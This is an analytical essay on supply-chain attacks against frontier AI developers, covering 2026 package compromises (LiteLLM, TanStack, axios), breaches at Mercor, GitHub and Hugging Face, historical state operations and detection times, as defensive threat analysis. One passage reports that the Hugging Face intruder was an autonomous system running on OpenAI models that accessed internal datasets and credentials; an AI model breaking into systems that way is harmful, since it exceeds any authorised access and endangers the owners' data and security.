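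The North Korean cases are good evidence that a state will use package attacks that take few resources, but only moderate evidence that a state would use them to steal AI. A group that wants cryptocurrency benefits from every extra victim, but for a spy with one target, extra victims mostly increase the risk of discovery.

A spy could use the same methods more selectively, though. The Mastra malware also collected a list of each machine's installed applications and running programs, which would help an attacker decide which machines to attack further. AWS describes other malicious packages that try to avoid researchers' test machines by checking whether they are on a real engineer's computer before they do anything. An attacker could use similar checks to activate malware only on chosen machines.

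### The criminal attacks

Criminals have caused more known damage to AI developers and their suppliers than the North Korean group has. In March, attackers compromised LiteLLM through a tampered security scanner that the project used to check its own software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner ran in an environment that held the credentials for publishing releases, so the attackers could take those credentials. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes.

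That was long enough to affect Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, though it wasn't clear how the gang got the data.

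The breach may have exposed customers' datasets and details of their unreleased AI projects, though Nolan describes reports of this as unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the exposure of training methods as fact. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while investigating whether the breach affected its proprietary training data.

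If the gang did get that material, it did so without breaking into a frontier developer. A free package provided a way into a contractor that worked for three of the five leading Western developers. Counting only the developers that use LiteLLM themselves would have missed this connection.

The TanStack attack of 11 May was part of a wider campaign that LiteLLM (2026) says affected more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, one of them from the French AI developer Mistral AI. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes. Reinhardt notes that these didn't include the libraries most engineers know TanStack for, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a famous package to get into a well-known company.

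The malware ran on the devices of two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's applications on several operating systems, so the company had to replace them, weeks after it replaced its Mac certificate because of axios. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the old certificates.

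OpenAI's signing certificates are valuable to an attacker because OpenAI also supplies software to other companies. An attacker who had a certificate could make malware look like ChatGPT or Codex, and software engineers at many other companies install Codex. The attacker would still have to get people to install the fake version, and OpenAI had arranged for Apple's security checks to block new Mac software signed with the old certificate.

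After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun to configure its systems to refuse very new packages, but the two employees' devices hadn't yet received the new settings. This is a fairly ordinary failure, and it shows that even a rich company can still have unprotected laptops almost six weeks after a warning.

OpenAI and Grafana Labs don't blame any government for the TanStack attack. The ransom demand at Grafana Labs suggests that criminals were responsible, though whoever demanded the money may not have poisoned the packages.

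LiteLLM suffered a second compromise on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the project had accidentally published an important key in May and removed the file when it noticed, but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of the project's repositories, and the project's release system then built and signed a malicious version. Because the signature was genuine, checking it would not have exposed the tampering.

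The malicious version was online for about two hours and had around 49,000 downloads. Many of those may have been repeat downloads by automated systems, so there were probably far fewer victims. Somebody soon tested which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Wiz thinks this fits a common crime in which thieves use AI services and leave the victim with the bill. A spy could have used the same credentials to look for training data or weights.

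### Services that hold everybody's code

A week after the TanStack attack, GitHub discovered an intruder in its systems. An employee had installed a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that the attackers had first hacked one of the add-on's developers in the wake of the TanStack attack. The malicious TanStack packages thus led, through the add-on, to a breach of the company that hosts public code for all five leading AI developers.

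GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company's findings are consistent with the attacker's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says these contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data. GitHub had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' own repositories, although its investigation was still open in late May. The company replaced the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its product that companies run on their own machines.

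GitHub didn't name the attacker, but it was probably a criminal, because the attacker announced how many repositories it had taken and a spy would not normally do that. A state with the same access might have kept quiet, studied the source code for flaws and looked for a way to reach particular customers. Reaching customers would have been much harder than copying GitHub's internal code, because GitHub presumably guards their private repositories more carefully than the code an ordinary employee can access.

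A year earlier, Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, had argued in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025) that hosted services had made companies dependent on a few suppliers, so one breach could quickly affect many customers. When each company ran its own software in its own way, an attacker had to deal with many different sets of defences.

Opet is even more concerned about the tokens that customers give these services. Companies used to keep their internal systems separated from the internet, and Opet thinks the tokens undo that. The letter's example is a calendar assistant with read-only access to corporate email, which is useful but could expose that email if somebody breaks into the company that runs the assistant.

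The letter comes from a large customer that wants its suppliers to spend more on security, so it isn't neutral. It mentions several incidents at the bank's suppliers over three years but gives few details. Its evidence about state attackers is Microsoft's warning about Silk Typhoon, so it adds no new case. But its argument fits developer services very well, because a service that builds or tests software needs access to the code and often needs credentials to deliver the result.

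Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a breach in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with public models. The intruder was an autonomous system running on OpenAI's models, as Fortune (2026) recounts, rather than a state or criminal group. A hostile intruder who got that far could presumably have taken the same credentials.

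### From an office laptop to the weights

None of these attacks is known to have reached a frontier developer's weights. OpenAI found no evidence that the TanStack attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Both devices belonged to what it calls its corporate environment, meaning its office systems.

OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, which makes its conclusion more credible, but it published its findings only two days after the attack. At that stage, Grafana Labs also believed it had replaced every stolen credential, but it was wrong. OpenAI may not have made the same mistake, but such an early statement is weaker evidence than a review done a month later.

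Several barriers could stop an attacker who has an engineer's laptop from reaching the weights. The engineer's account may not have permission to open them, and the systems that hold them may accept connections only from particular machines. A company can also require a second person to approve access and limit how fast data can leave those systems. Both controls still apply to an attacker with a stolen password. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced both for its weights.

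Those limits matter more if Lapsus$ took four terabytes from Mercor, as it claimed. That is twice the size of a 2-terabyte model, so a large file's size doesn't protect it from theft unless someone restricts or monitors the traffic.

Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP tried to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. At a frontier developer, this would be much easier if the first machine compromised were the laptop of someone who administers the training cluster. Separate devices for administrators reduce this risk, but one person can undo that protection by saving an administrative password on the wrong machine.

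The attacker might not need to log in to the cluster if it can get code to run there. Training and serving software usually starts in a repository on the office side, and the developer then moves it into the cluster. If the attacker could change that repository, the developer could deliver the tampered code itself, much as LiteLLM's own release system delivered malware in October. The most important defence is probably to have a second engineer review each change before it goes in, but reviewers read the developer's own code much more closely than the thousands of packages it depends on.

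An attacker could get into the cluster even more simply through packages that already run there, including the core frameworks and their dependencies, because the developer installs them itself. Keeping the cluster off the internet would stop most malware of the 2026 kind, which has to send stolen credentials out or fetch further instructions. It would be less effective against code written to corrupt a training run, which wouldn't need to contact anyone.

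Research findings are much less protected than weights, because engineers need them for everyday work. An engineer's laptop may hold the code for a new training method, and it probably has access to the documents and chat messages that explain it. A state that wants research may only need to reach the office systems. OpenAI says the TanStack attackers took only credentials from its repositories, but the malware was designed to look for credentials, and a spy with the same access would have looked for research instead.

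We therefore can't easily tell how well the barriers around the weights would protect them against a state. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at about level three on RAND's scale, we would expect criminals to reach the office systems and get no further, which is what happened at OpenAI. A state could start with the same stolen credential and then spend a year and $10 million on getting through the remaining barriers.

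Some of Google's findings also count against the view that spies prefer the easiest route. Vanderlee and Carrera say that traditional supply-chain compromise remains rare, but that most of the few cases they identified in 2025 and early 2026 were espionage with deliberately narrow targeting. In one, attackers tampered with the installer for the program DAEMON Tools, profiled the machines it reached and continued the attack on only a few, including some at government and scientific organisations in Belarus and Thailand. The big open-source campaigns were mainly financially motivated.

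Spies may avoid popular packages because so many people watch them, and may prefer to quietly change one supplier's product. They may also use packages so selectively that nobody has noticed, or investigators may have mistaken some spies for criminals. A longer record of state operations is better evidence for choosing between these explanations than one unusually busy year.

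## What states have chosen in the past, and how often they attack suppliers at all

A state that wants something from a frontier developer may not need to go through a supplier. It could recruit an employee, trick an engineer into giving up a password, or exploit a flaw in one of the developer's internet-facing firewalls or remote-access devices. On this fourth view, direct routes like these rank above every shared supplier because states usually get into companies this way.

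Past operations are the obvious test of all four views. Almost all the useful cases come from other industries, apart from the axios attack, which reached OpenAI along with many other organisations.

### Going straight to the developer

RAND partly supports the direct-route view. It concluded that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others, so a bribed administrator can still steal the weights of a developer that checks every driver and package. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to steal weights. The 32 experts it interviewed differed on how feasible such recruitment was but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

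RAND shows that a state has many routes to choose from, so a developer that vets its staff carefully may still install a tampered update. RAND's finding does not show that a state would try an insider before a supplier.

The best-known alleged theft from a frontier developer involved an insider. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. They later added charges of economic espionage, alleging that the engineer meant to benefit the Chinese government. There is no public evidence that an intelligence service directed the theft. It did not require compromising a supplier and took very little technical skill.

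An attack through a supplier usually starts with a direct attack too, but on the supplier rather than the final target. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, notes that attackers may tamper with software after infiltrating its maker's networks or personnel. *Broken Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in which intruders phished a software company in Mongolia, then used its updates to reach its customers. More than 430 Mongolian government agencies used the company's software.

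A state that goes through a supplier therefore has to succeed twice. As an invented example, suppose it has a 20% chance of getting into the supplier and a 50% chance of getting from there to a particular developer's weights. Its chance against that developer is 10%, so a direct attack with a 15% chance would be better. But if four developers use the product, the supplier operation would get the weights of 0.4 developers on average, compared with 0.15 for one direct attack. The direct route is thus most attractive to a state that wants only one company's secrets.

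Google's evidence also suggests that states don't often tamper with vendors' products. In July 2026, Vanderlee and Carrera judged with high confidence that such attacks remain rare. Their judgement doesn't cover open-source packages or the theft of a supplier's credentials, and Silk Typhoon used credential theft against IT companies.

Supplier attacks may be rare overall but still common against the best-defended targets. States phish thousands of people, many of them at organisations where phishing is enough. They may compromise a supplier mainly when a target is valuable and hard to break into. A single compromised supplier can also lead to dozens of victims, so supplier attacks make up a larger share of successful break-ins than of operations.

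Some groups use both kinds of route at once. SecurityWeek reports that APT24, a group linked to China, combined supply-chain compromise with several forms of deception in a campaign that lasted nearly three years. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes a similar mix in a campaign that researchers at the security firm Sekoia link to Russia. The hackers broke into some websites, imitated others, and for about a week tampered with a script that a web-analytics company supplied to its customers' sites. All three routes delivered the same malware to visitors' phones. An attacker with this many options may have no single first target, because it can try several and continue with whichever works.

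### The Atlantic Council's dataset

*Breaking trust*, a July 2020 report from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, collects 115 incidents from the previous ten years. The Council's researchers searched by hand through news articles, industry reports and technical write-ups. For each incident, they recorded which code was affected, how the attackers changed it, how it reached victims and who was probably responsible. *Software Supply Chain Security*, from the Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, divides the 115 into 82 attacks and 33 disclosures of flaws that attackers could have used.

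The Council counts an attack when someone breaks into a piece of software, such as a driver or package, and alters it to reach its users. That definition would exclude Storm-0558's theft of Microsoft's signing key, because nobody altered any software, so the dataset is a poor guide to attacks on cloud control planes. The dataset also includes malicious phone apps that attackers wrote themselves and uploaded to an app store, which have little to do with shared suppliers.

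The Council attributes 27 of the attacks to states, about a third of the 82.

| Country | Attacks | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | Eight used hijacked updates, and most were aimed at companies |
| Russia | 5 | Three reached the energy industry, and all five spread in more than one way |
| United States | 3 | Included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and is also attributed to Israel |
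| North Korea | 1 | Hijacked updates to attack South Korean government websites |
| Iran | 1 (weak attribution) | Went through suppliers to industrial companies |
| Egypt, India, Vietnam | 1 each | Put malicious apps in official app stores |

The country figures add up to 24. The Council seems to reach 27 by adding three attacks from 2011 and 2012 that it thinks states probably carried out but doesn't attribute to a particular country.

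In a hijacked update, the attacker takes over the system a vendor uses to send out new versions. The Council found that states or other very capable attackers were generally responsible for such attacks. All 11 Chinese attacks either took data or could have. China's record therefore fits quite well with a plan to steal secrets from technology companies through their vendors.

In 2020, most open-source attackers were criminals, and their attacks were generally discovered quickly. The dataset would have been good evidence then against ranking open-source packages as a state's top target, but it is much weaker evidence now because North Korean hackers have since poisoned several popular packages.

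Later editions are larger, but they don't establish how often states attack suppliers. Herr and colleagues counted 138 incidents in March 2021 and tied 30 of them to states. DFRLab lists 161 incidents for the 2021 update and 250 for 2023, of which 168 were attacks. DFRLab's *Kink in the Chain* (2023) reports that most of the open-source attacks used malicious packages that imitated genuine ones, often under a slightly misspelled name. An engineer has to make a mistake to install such a package, so it is a less reliable way into a particular company than a tampered version of a package the company already uses.

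The 2023 edition also includes a case in which one supply-chain compromise led to another. Attackers tampered with a financial trading program, and a copy of it gave them access to 3CX, a company that makes software for business phone calls. They then tampered with 3CX's product. Google attributes the attack on 3CX to North Korean spies. A state could likewise reach a chip vendor or cloud provider by first compromising one of its suppliers, a company that no AI developer deals with.

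Between the 2020 and March 2021 editions, the number of attacks linked to China fell from 11 to eight, and the number linked to Russia fell from five to four. The later Russian total includes SolarWinds, which wasn't public when the first edition appeared, so at least two earlier attributions to Russia must have been removed. The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) warns that the database's entries for attackers often contain best guesses. It is safer to conclude that China and Russia each account for several known cases than to compare exact totals.

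### Infecting many and choosing a few

Several of the best-documented operations used selective activation.

| Operation | Likely attacker | Received the tampered product | Chosen for further attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | A group linked to China | About 2.27 million users | Systems at about 20 technology companies |
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | Possibly a group linked to China | Nearly a million machines | 600 machines sought |
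| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Lotus Blossom, an espionage group | Total not public | Total not public, with effects seen in South Korea and France |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | An espionage group that Google doesn't link to a country | Total not public | A few, including government and scientific organisations in Belarus and Thailand |

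SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which administrators use to manage their networks. Herr and colleagues recount how intruders got into the company in 2019 and reached its build system, which turns source code into a finished program. The intruders added a back door there, and SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered program and sent it to customers in the first half of 2020. The back door stayed inactive for two weeks, then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The intruders installed further tools only on networks that interested them.

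SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update. The 18,000 often given as the number of victims is the maximum number of customers who downloaded the update, and SolarWinds explains that some of them could not have been affected. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports that the company based its estimate partly on records of internet traffic and called it consistent with US government estimates. That agreement matters because SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number.

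The US government's count, which seems slightly higher, covers the whole campaign, including break-ins by other means, as BNN Bloomberg's *SolarWinds Says Russian Group Likely Took Data During Cyber Attack* notes. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the adviser, said that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, likewise lists the tampered update as only one of the ways the hackers got in.

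Herr and colleagues cite a CISA estimate that up to 30% of the victims had no connection with SolarWinds software. If so, the attackers reached at least 76 of the roughly 109 victims through the update, which fits the company's figure. They therefore exploited at most about one in 180 of the customers who downloaded the update.

The recipients included Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, so a Russian back door reached companies that supply AI developers. The attackers, though, mainly wanted email and office files. In nearly every case that the security firm FireEye observed, they abused Microsoft's identity products to move through the victim's network, and they often entered its cloud accounts too. Orion let them into the network, and control of the identity system then gave them access to what they wanted. SolarWinds is therefore evidence that a cloud control plane is a valuable target, as well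 as a vendor's updates.

The CCleaner attack is a closer match to an attack on AI developers, because its targets were technology companies. Intruders used a stolen remote-access login to enter a developer's workstation at the company that made CCleaner, a popular tool for clearing unwanted files from a computer, and moved through the network outside working hours. Their tampered version of the program sent them basic details of each computer it was installed on. They then sent a second, stealthier program to systems at about 20 technology companies, apparently to steal intellectual property. Those companies could easily have left a free consumer program off a list of their critical suppliers.

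The attackers behind ShadowHammer, the operation that used ASUS's own certificates, chose their victims in advance. They tampered with the tool that updates drivers and firmware on ASUS machines. The malware checked each machine's network hardware address against a list of 600 and installed a further program only if it found a match. The attackers must have already known a good deal about those machines to make the list, perhaps from an earlier break-in. A state could target an AI cluster the same way if it first learned the cluster's addresses from an employee or another supplier.

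Between June and December 2025, attackers compromised the servers that delivered updates for Notepad++, a text editor that many programmers use. Google found affected organisations in only two countries. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* links the operation to a group that has spied for more than a decade and has no credible connection with extortion or other crime. A programmer's text editor runs on the same laptops that hold AI developers' source code, although it isn't one of the products those developers obviously share.

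After a first wave aimed mainly at Russia, Brazil and Turkey, the DAEMON Tools attackers chose their victims much as the CCleaner attackers did.

North Korean hackers carried out the most selective of these attacks in 2025. They deceived a developer at a company that made software for approving cryptocurrency transactions, then changed the software to alter one particular customer's transactions. Vanderlee and Carrera put the theft at about $1.4 billion. The hackers did not need access to the customer's own systems. A supplier can therefore be the best route even to a single target, which is a serious exception to the argument that states should attack one company directly.

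Attackers don't always choose their targets so carefully. In the Kingslayer operation, a group linked to China tampered with a program that administrators use to read computer logs. The program's maker had customers that included military organisations, banks and telephone companies. Almost five years after the operation began, Herr and colleagues could not establish how many of these customers the group had compromised. Sekoia couldn't tell whether the Russian phone campaign of 2026 targeted particular people or any unpatched phone.

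### NotPetya

NotPetya is the clearest case of a state spreading malware through a supplier without restraint. In 2017 the Russian group Sandworm tampered with an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. According to the Atlantic Council, the malware copied itself from machine to machine using methods stolen from US intelligence, and made the computers useless. Sandworm aimed it at Ukraine, but it quickly spread around the world, disrupting companies such as Maersk, FedEx and Merck and causing more than $10 billion in damage.

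A spy would have little reason to copy this, because the victim would notice the wrecked computers. A saboteur might, if it cared more about causing damage than about who suffered it. But a Chinese saboteur that used an NVIDIA driver this way would have to either accept damage to clusters in China or spare them, as ShadowHammer used an address list to spare most ASUS customers.

The attackers behind NotPetya may have chosen M.E.Doc because so many companies in Ukraine used it for their taxes. Other states have picked software for similar reasons. North Korean hackers exploited a program that South Korean banks and government websites often require visitors to install. In 2020, attackers with probable links to China tampered with software from Vietnam's official provider of digital signatures, which is mandatory for some purposes. An attacker who wants to reach a whole group of people can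 look for a product that the group can't avoid. For frontier developers, NVIDIA's drivers are fairly close to unavoidable.

### Operations attributed to the United States and its allies

American and allied agencies have used suppliers too. In 2012, researchers exposed Flame, a large spying program they found mostly in the Middle East. According to Herr and colleagues, *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had created it to gather information on Iran's nuclear programme, though no official source has confirmed who created it or why.

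The Flame malware could pass as a Microsoft Windows update. Microsoft signed its updates, but part of its signing system still relied on MD5, an old method of turning a file into a short fingerprint. Researchers had known for years that two different files could have the same MD5 fingerprint. Flame's developers found a new way to produce such a match and used it to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, so Windows accepted the malware as genuine.

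Flame's developers forged Microsoft's signature without having to break into the company. This let them imitate one of the most widely used products in the world, yet Flame infected only about 1,000 systems. A state that could forge a chip vendor's signature in the same way could pass off its own driver as the vendor's, but it would still have to deliver the driver to the cluster. Producing such a forgery should be much harder now, because software companies have replaced MD5, the hash function whose weakness Flame exploited.

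Stuxnet is a more direct precedent for attacks through drivers. The attackers stole signing keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies and used them to sign malicious drivers, which Windows loaded. As with Flame, they used a vendor's identity without tampering with its releases. This is strong evidence that states value a driver's privileges and can obtain the signing keys needed to gain them, but not that a state could insert code into NVIDIA's own driver unnoticed by the company.

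In the reported operation against Gemalto, state agencies stole secrets from a supplier instead of changing its product. Gemalto, a Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, each of which holds a secret key that protects a phone's calls and data. In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the British agency GCHQ and the American NSA had broken into the company to steal these keys in bulk. With the keys, the agencies could decrypt mobile calls without asking a phone company for help or leaving any trace on its network.

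After investigating, Gemalto agreed that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but said they had entered only its office networks and could not have taken keys on a massive scale. The leaked documents are good evidence of what the agencies wanted, but weaker evidence of how much they got. The plan resembles Storm-0558's use of a Microsoft key, since in both cases one supplier's secrets could give access to the communications of many people. It also suggests that China is not the only state that attacks suppliers for their keys.

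The American company Juniper Networks sold firewalls that used an encryption method developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The method relied on a fixed number, and whoever chose that number could potentially read the encrypted traffic. Herr and colleagues cite leaked material suggesting that the NSA knew of this weakness and may have left it there deliberately. In 2012 unknown attackers got into Juniper's development process and replaced the number with their own. Users of the firewalls included the FBI and the US Department of Defense.

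The Juniper case is the closest of these to a hardware company unknowingly shipping tampered low-level software. It also supports NVIDIA's argument that a deliberate back door is dangerous because someone else may take it over.

### What the public record leaves out

All these cases became public, and most have at least a tentative attribution. An operation enters the record only if somebody discovers it, recognises what happened and publishes it. Classifying it as a state attack also requires evidence of who was responsible. Methods that are hard to discover are therefore under-represented.

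Uneven detection can greatly distort the record of past attacks. Suppose states carried out 100 attacks through packages and 100 through firmware, and 50 of the package attacks became public but only two of the firmware attacks did. The record would show 25 times as many attacks through packages. Nobody knows what share of each kind of attack becomes public, so the count can't be corrected. RAND warns that an analysis of detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced methods are.

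RAND also cites a 2013 report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The Atlantic Council found 27 state attacks on software supply chains in about a decade, only three of them attributed to the United States. The gap is probably partly because such attacks are a small part of what states do, and partly because many never became public. The Council calls its dataset a lower bound and draws no conclusions from it about how often attacks occur.

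Attackers also keep finding ways to leave less evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes a campaign between April and July 2026 in which someone repeatedly changed the update servers of a software company, AOMEI. After five to ten minutes, the servers went back to delivering genuine versions, so a researcher who downloaded an update an hour later would have found nothing wrong. Google had never seen such short windows in an attack of this kind, but any earlier attacks that used the same method may have escaped notice.

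Some supplier relationships may be compromised from the start. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. For decades the company sold rigged machines to governments around the world. A search for break-ins would not have found this operation, because the agencies owned the company.

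The record also covers some countries better than others. Most reports come from security firms in the United States and allied countries, and the Atlantic Council says that its dataset concentrates on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran and understates attacks by developing countries. American operations are probably under-represented as well, because much of what is public about them comes from large leaks, which are unusual.

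These biases distort the record in different directions. Attacks through firmware, or from inside a cloud provider, are probably under-represented because customers have few ways of seeing them. Poisoned open-source packages are probably over-represented because anyone can download and examine them. A mass phishing campaign leaves thousands of emails behind, but a recruited employee who copies files with normal permissions may leave nothing suspicious. Publicity can also make supplier attacks look more common than they are, because journalists are much more interested in a tampered update at 18,000 organisations than in another stolen password.

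### Which AI suppliers resemble past targets

Among known state attacks through suppliers, those using vendors' updates have the longest record. The products were often tools with broad access to other machines, such as Orion and the log reader in Kingslayer. Herr and colleagues found that attackers frequently targeted administrative and security tools, because these have extensive permissions and often sit on machines that get less security checking than ordinary ones.

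Chip drivers, like these products, run with high privilege and receive regular signed updates. But most of the compromised vendors were much smaller than NVIDIA and probably much easier to break into. ASUS and Juniper are the main exceptions among hardware companies. The known cases are therefore stronger evidence that a state would want to control an AI developer's drivers than that it would start by attacking the company that writes them.

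A closer match may be the commercial software that administrators use to monitor, back up and remotely manage an AI developer's machines. Some of it falls under developer services, and some of it fits none of the five classes well. Companies rarely announce which of these products they use, so outsiders can't count how many frontier developers share one.

The history of state attacks on control planes is shorter but more recent. Storm-0558 and the SolarWinds attackers both wanted email and got it by abusing an identity system. The evidence that states use open-source packages is also recent and mostly involves North Korea, and the usual motive is money. Very few firmware attacks are known, but firmware is also where an unknown case would be least surprising. The Equation Group used firmware to stay on computers it had already entered.

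Direct routes probably outnumber all of these combined, but that is a poor basis for estimating how likely a state is to attack an AI developer through a supplier. None of the past operations described here was an attempt to copy terabytes of model weights from a guarded cluster, and the record leaves out attempts that failed without becoming public. A state that has already tried phishing and recruitment at a developer without success would also weigh suppliers differently from one that is just beginning.

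Selective activation makes it hard for developers to learn from their own experience. The attackers did nothing more to at least 99% of the customers who downloaded the tampered Orion update. A frontier developer might be among the few that an attacker chose, so it should not be much reassured when a supplier's other customers report no problems.

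## How soon each kind of compromise is discovered

Spies who go further on only a few of the machines they compromise do so largely to delay discovery. The first disagreement between the rival views is over how long a compromise of each class of supplier goes unnoticed. A route that stays open for three hours may be enough to steal passwords, but not to stay inside a training cluster for a year.

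Published discovery times measure different intervals. Reports on malicious packages usually give the time from upload to removal. For a vendor's update, the useful figure is the time from the first tampered release to its discovery, and for an intrusion it is the dwell time, from the attacker's first access to detection.

| Class | Incident | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | axios, March 2026 | Under 3 hours | Release to removal |
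| Open-source packages | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | Upload to quarantine |
| Open-source packages | LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours | Upload to removal |
| Open-source packages | xz Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | First tampered release to discovery |
| Vendors' updates | CCleaner, 2017 | About 4 weeks | First tampered release to discovery |
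| Vendors' updates | Notepad++, 2025 | Up to 6 months | Start of the attack to the end of the attackers' access |
| Vendors' updates | ShadowHammer, 2018 | About 7 months | Start of the attack to discovery |
| Vendors' updates | SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months | First tampered update to discovery |
| Cloud control planes | Storm-0558, 2023 | At least 31 days | First known access to a customer's first alert |
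| Software built into network devices | Juniper, 2012 | About 3 years | Tampering to discovery |
| Direct intrusions through unmonitored devices | BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025 | 393 days on average | Entry to discovery |

No public case shows how long it takes to discover a tampered AI chip driver or tampered firmware in an AI server. The closest comparison is the compromise of Juniper's firewalls, but a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

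The 40-minute figure for LiteLLM in March comes from Dholakia and Jaff, who run the project. PyPI's incident report gives 1 hour 19 minutes until the first user complained, then another 1 hour 12 minutes until PyPI quarantined the package. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and keeps the records. The download counts also differ. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version, whereas PyPI counted over 119,000 across the whole attack.

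### Who noticed, and how

Package registries are public, so security companies can scan new versions as they appear. One company's scanner flagged the malicious component used against axios within six minutes, according to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*. But the scanner couldn't block anything, and the attackers then published the axios versions that installed the component. The security firm Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds later and eventually confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers, VentureBeat (2026) reports. According to the security site rfxn, the first community report came at about 02:00 UTC and the removal at 03:29.

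PyPI has tried to shorten the wait by giving extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger an automatic quarantine. That is how PyPI quarantined telnyx, another package that attackers compromised after the same security scanner leaked credentials. The quarantine still came 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, and nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported a problem.

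Several discoveries depended on luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that the March version of LiteLLM contained a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware, and Willison (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to find out whom to tell. The xz Utils back door was discovered because a software engineer wondered why remote logins had become slightly slower. The engineer had no connection with the project, as a participant in the online discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* points out.

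The security firm FireEye discovered the SolarWinds compromise after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. It investigated its own network and traced the intrusion to SolarWinds' Orion software. The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion through a log that it had paid extra for.

Outsiders usually discovered the compromise before the vendor did. They alerted ASUS, SolarWinds, Microsoft and the makers of CCleaner and Notepad++. The exception was Juniper, whose own engineers found the unauthorised code during a review, but only after three years. A developer that relied on its suppliers to warn it would therefore have waited a long time in most of these cases.

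Companies in general do somewhat better at finding intruders in their own networks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the Google-owned firm's investigations in 2025, found that 52% of victims first spotted the activity themselves and 34% heard from an outside organisation. The remaining 14% heard from the attackers, mostly extortion gangs. Spies don't notify their victims, who therefore have one fewer way to find out.

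### Why some devices hide intruders for a year

BRICKSTORM is a back door that suspected Chinese spies installed at American law firms, technology companies and providers of online services. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the intruders went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. The median time to discovery was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage cases. An average isn't directly comparable with a median, because a few very long intrusions can raise it, but the BRICKSTORM intruders went undiscovered for much longer than most.

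The attackers avoided detection mainly by hiding on devices that companies monitor poorly. Companies usually put monitoring software on laptops and ordinary servers, where it records what each program does and raises an alert if something looks wrong. Customers can't install this software on firewalls, remote-access devices and many other network appliances, because these run the manufacturer's own operating system. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often keep poor inventories of these devices, leave them out of central logging and don't assign anyone on the security team to watch them.

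The intruders moved from the appliances to the servers that manage virtual machines. They usually signed in with valid passwords, probably captured on the devices they already controlled. In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that held an organisation's credentials. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In one logged example, the copy existed for less than half an hour.

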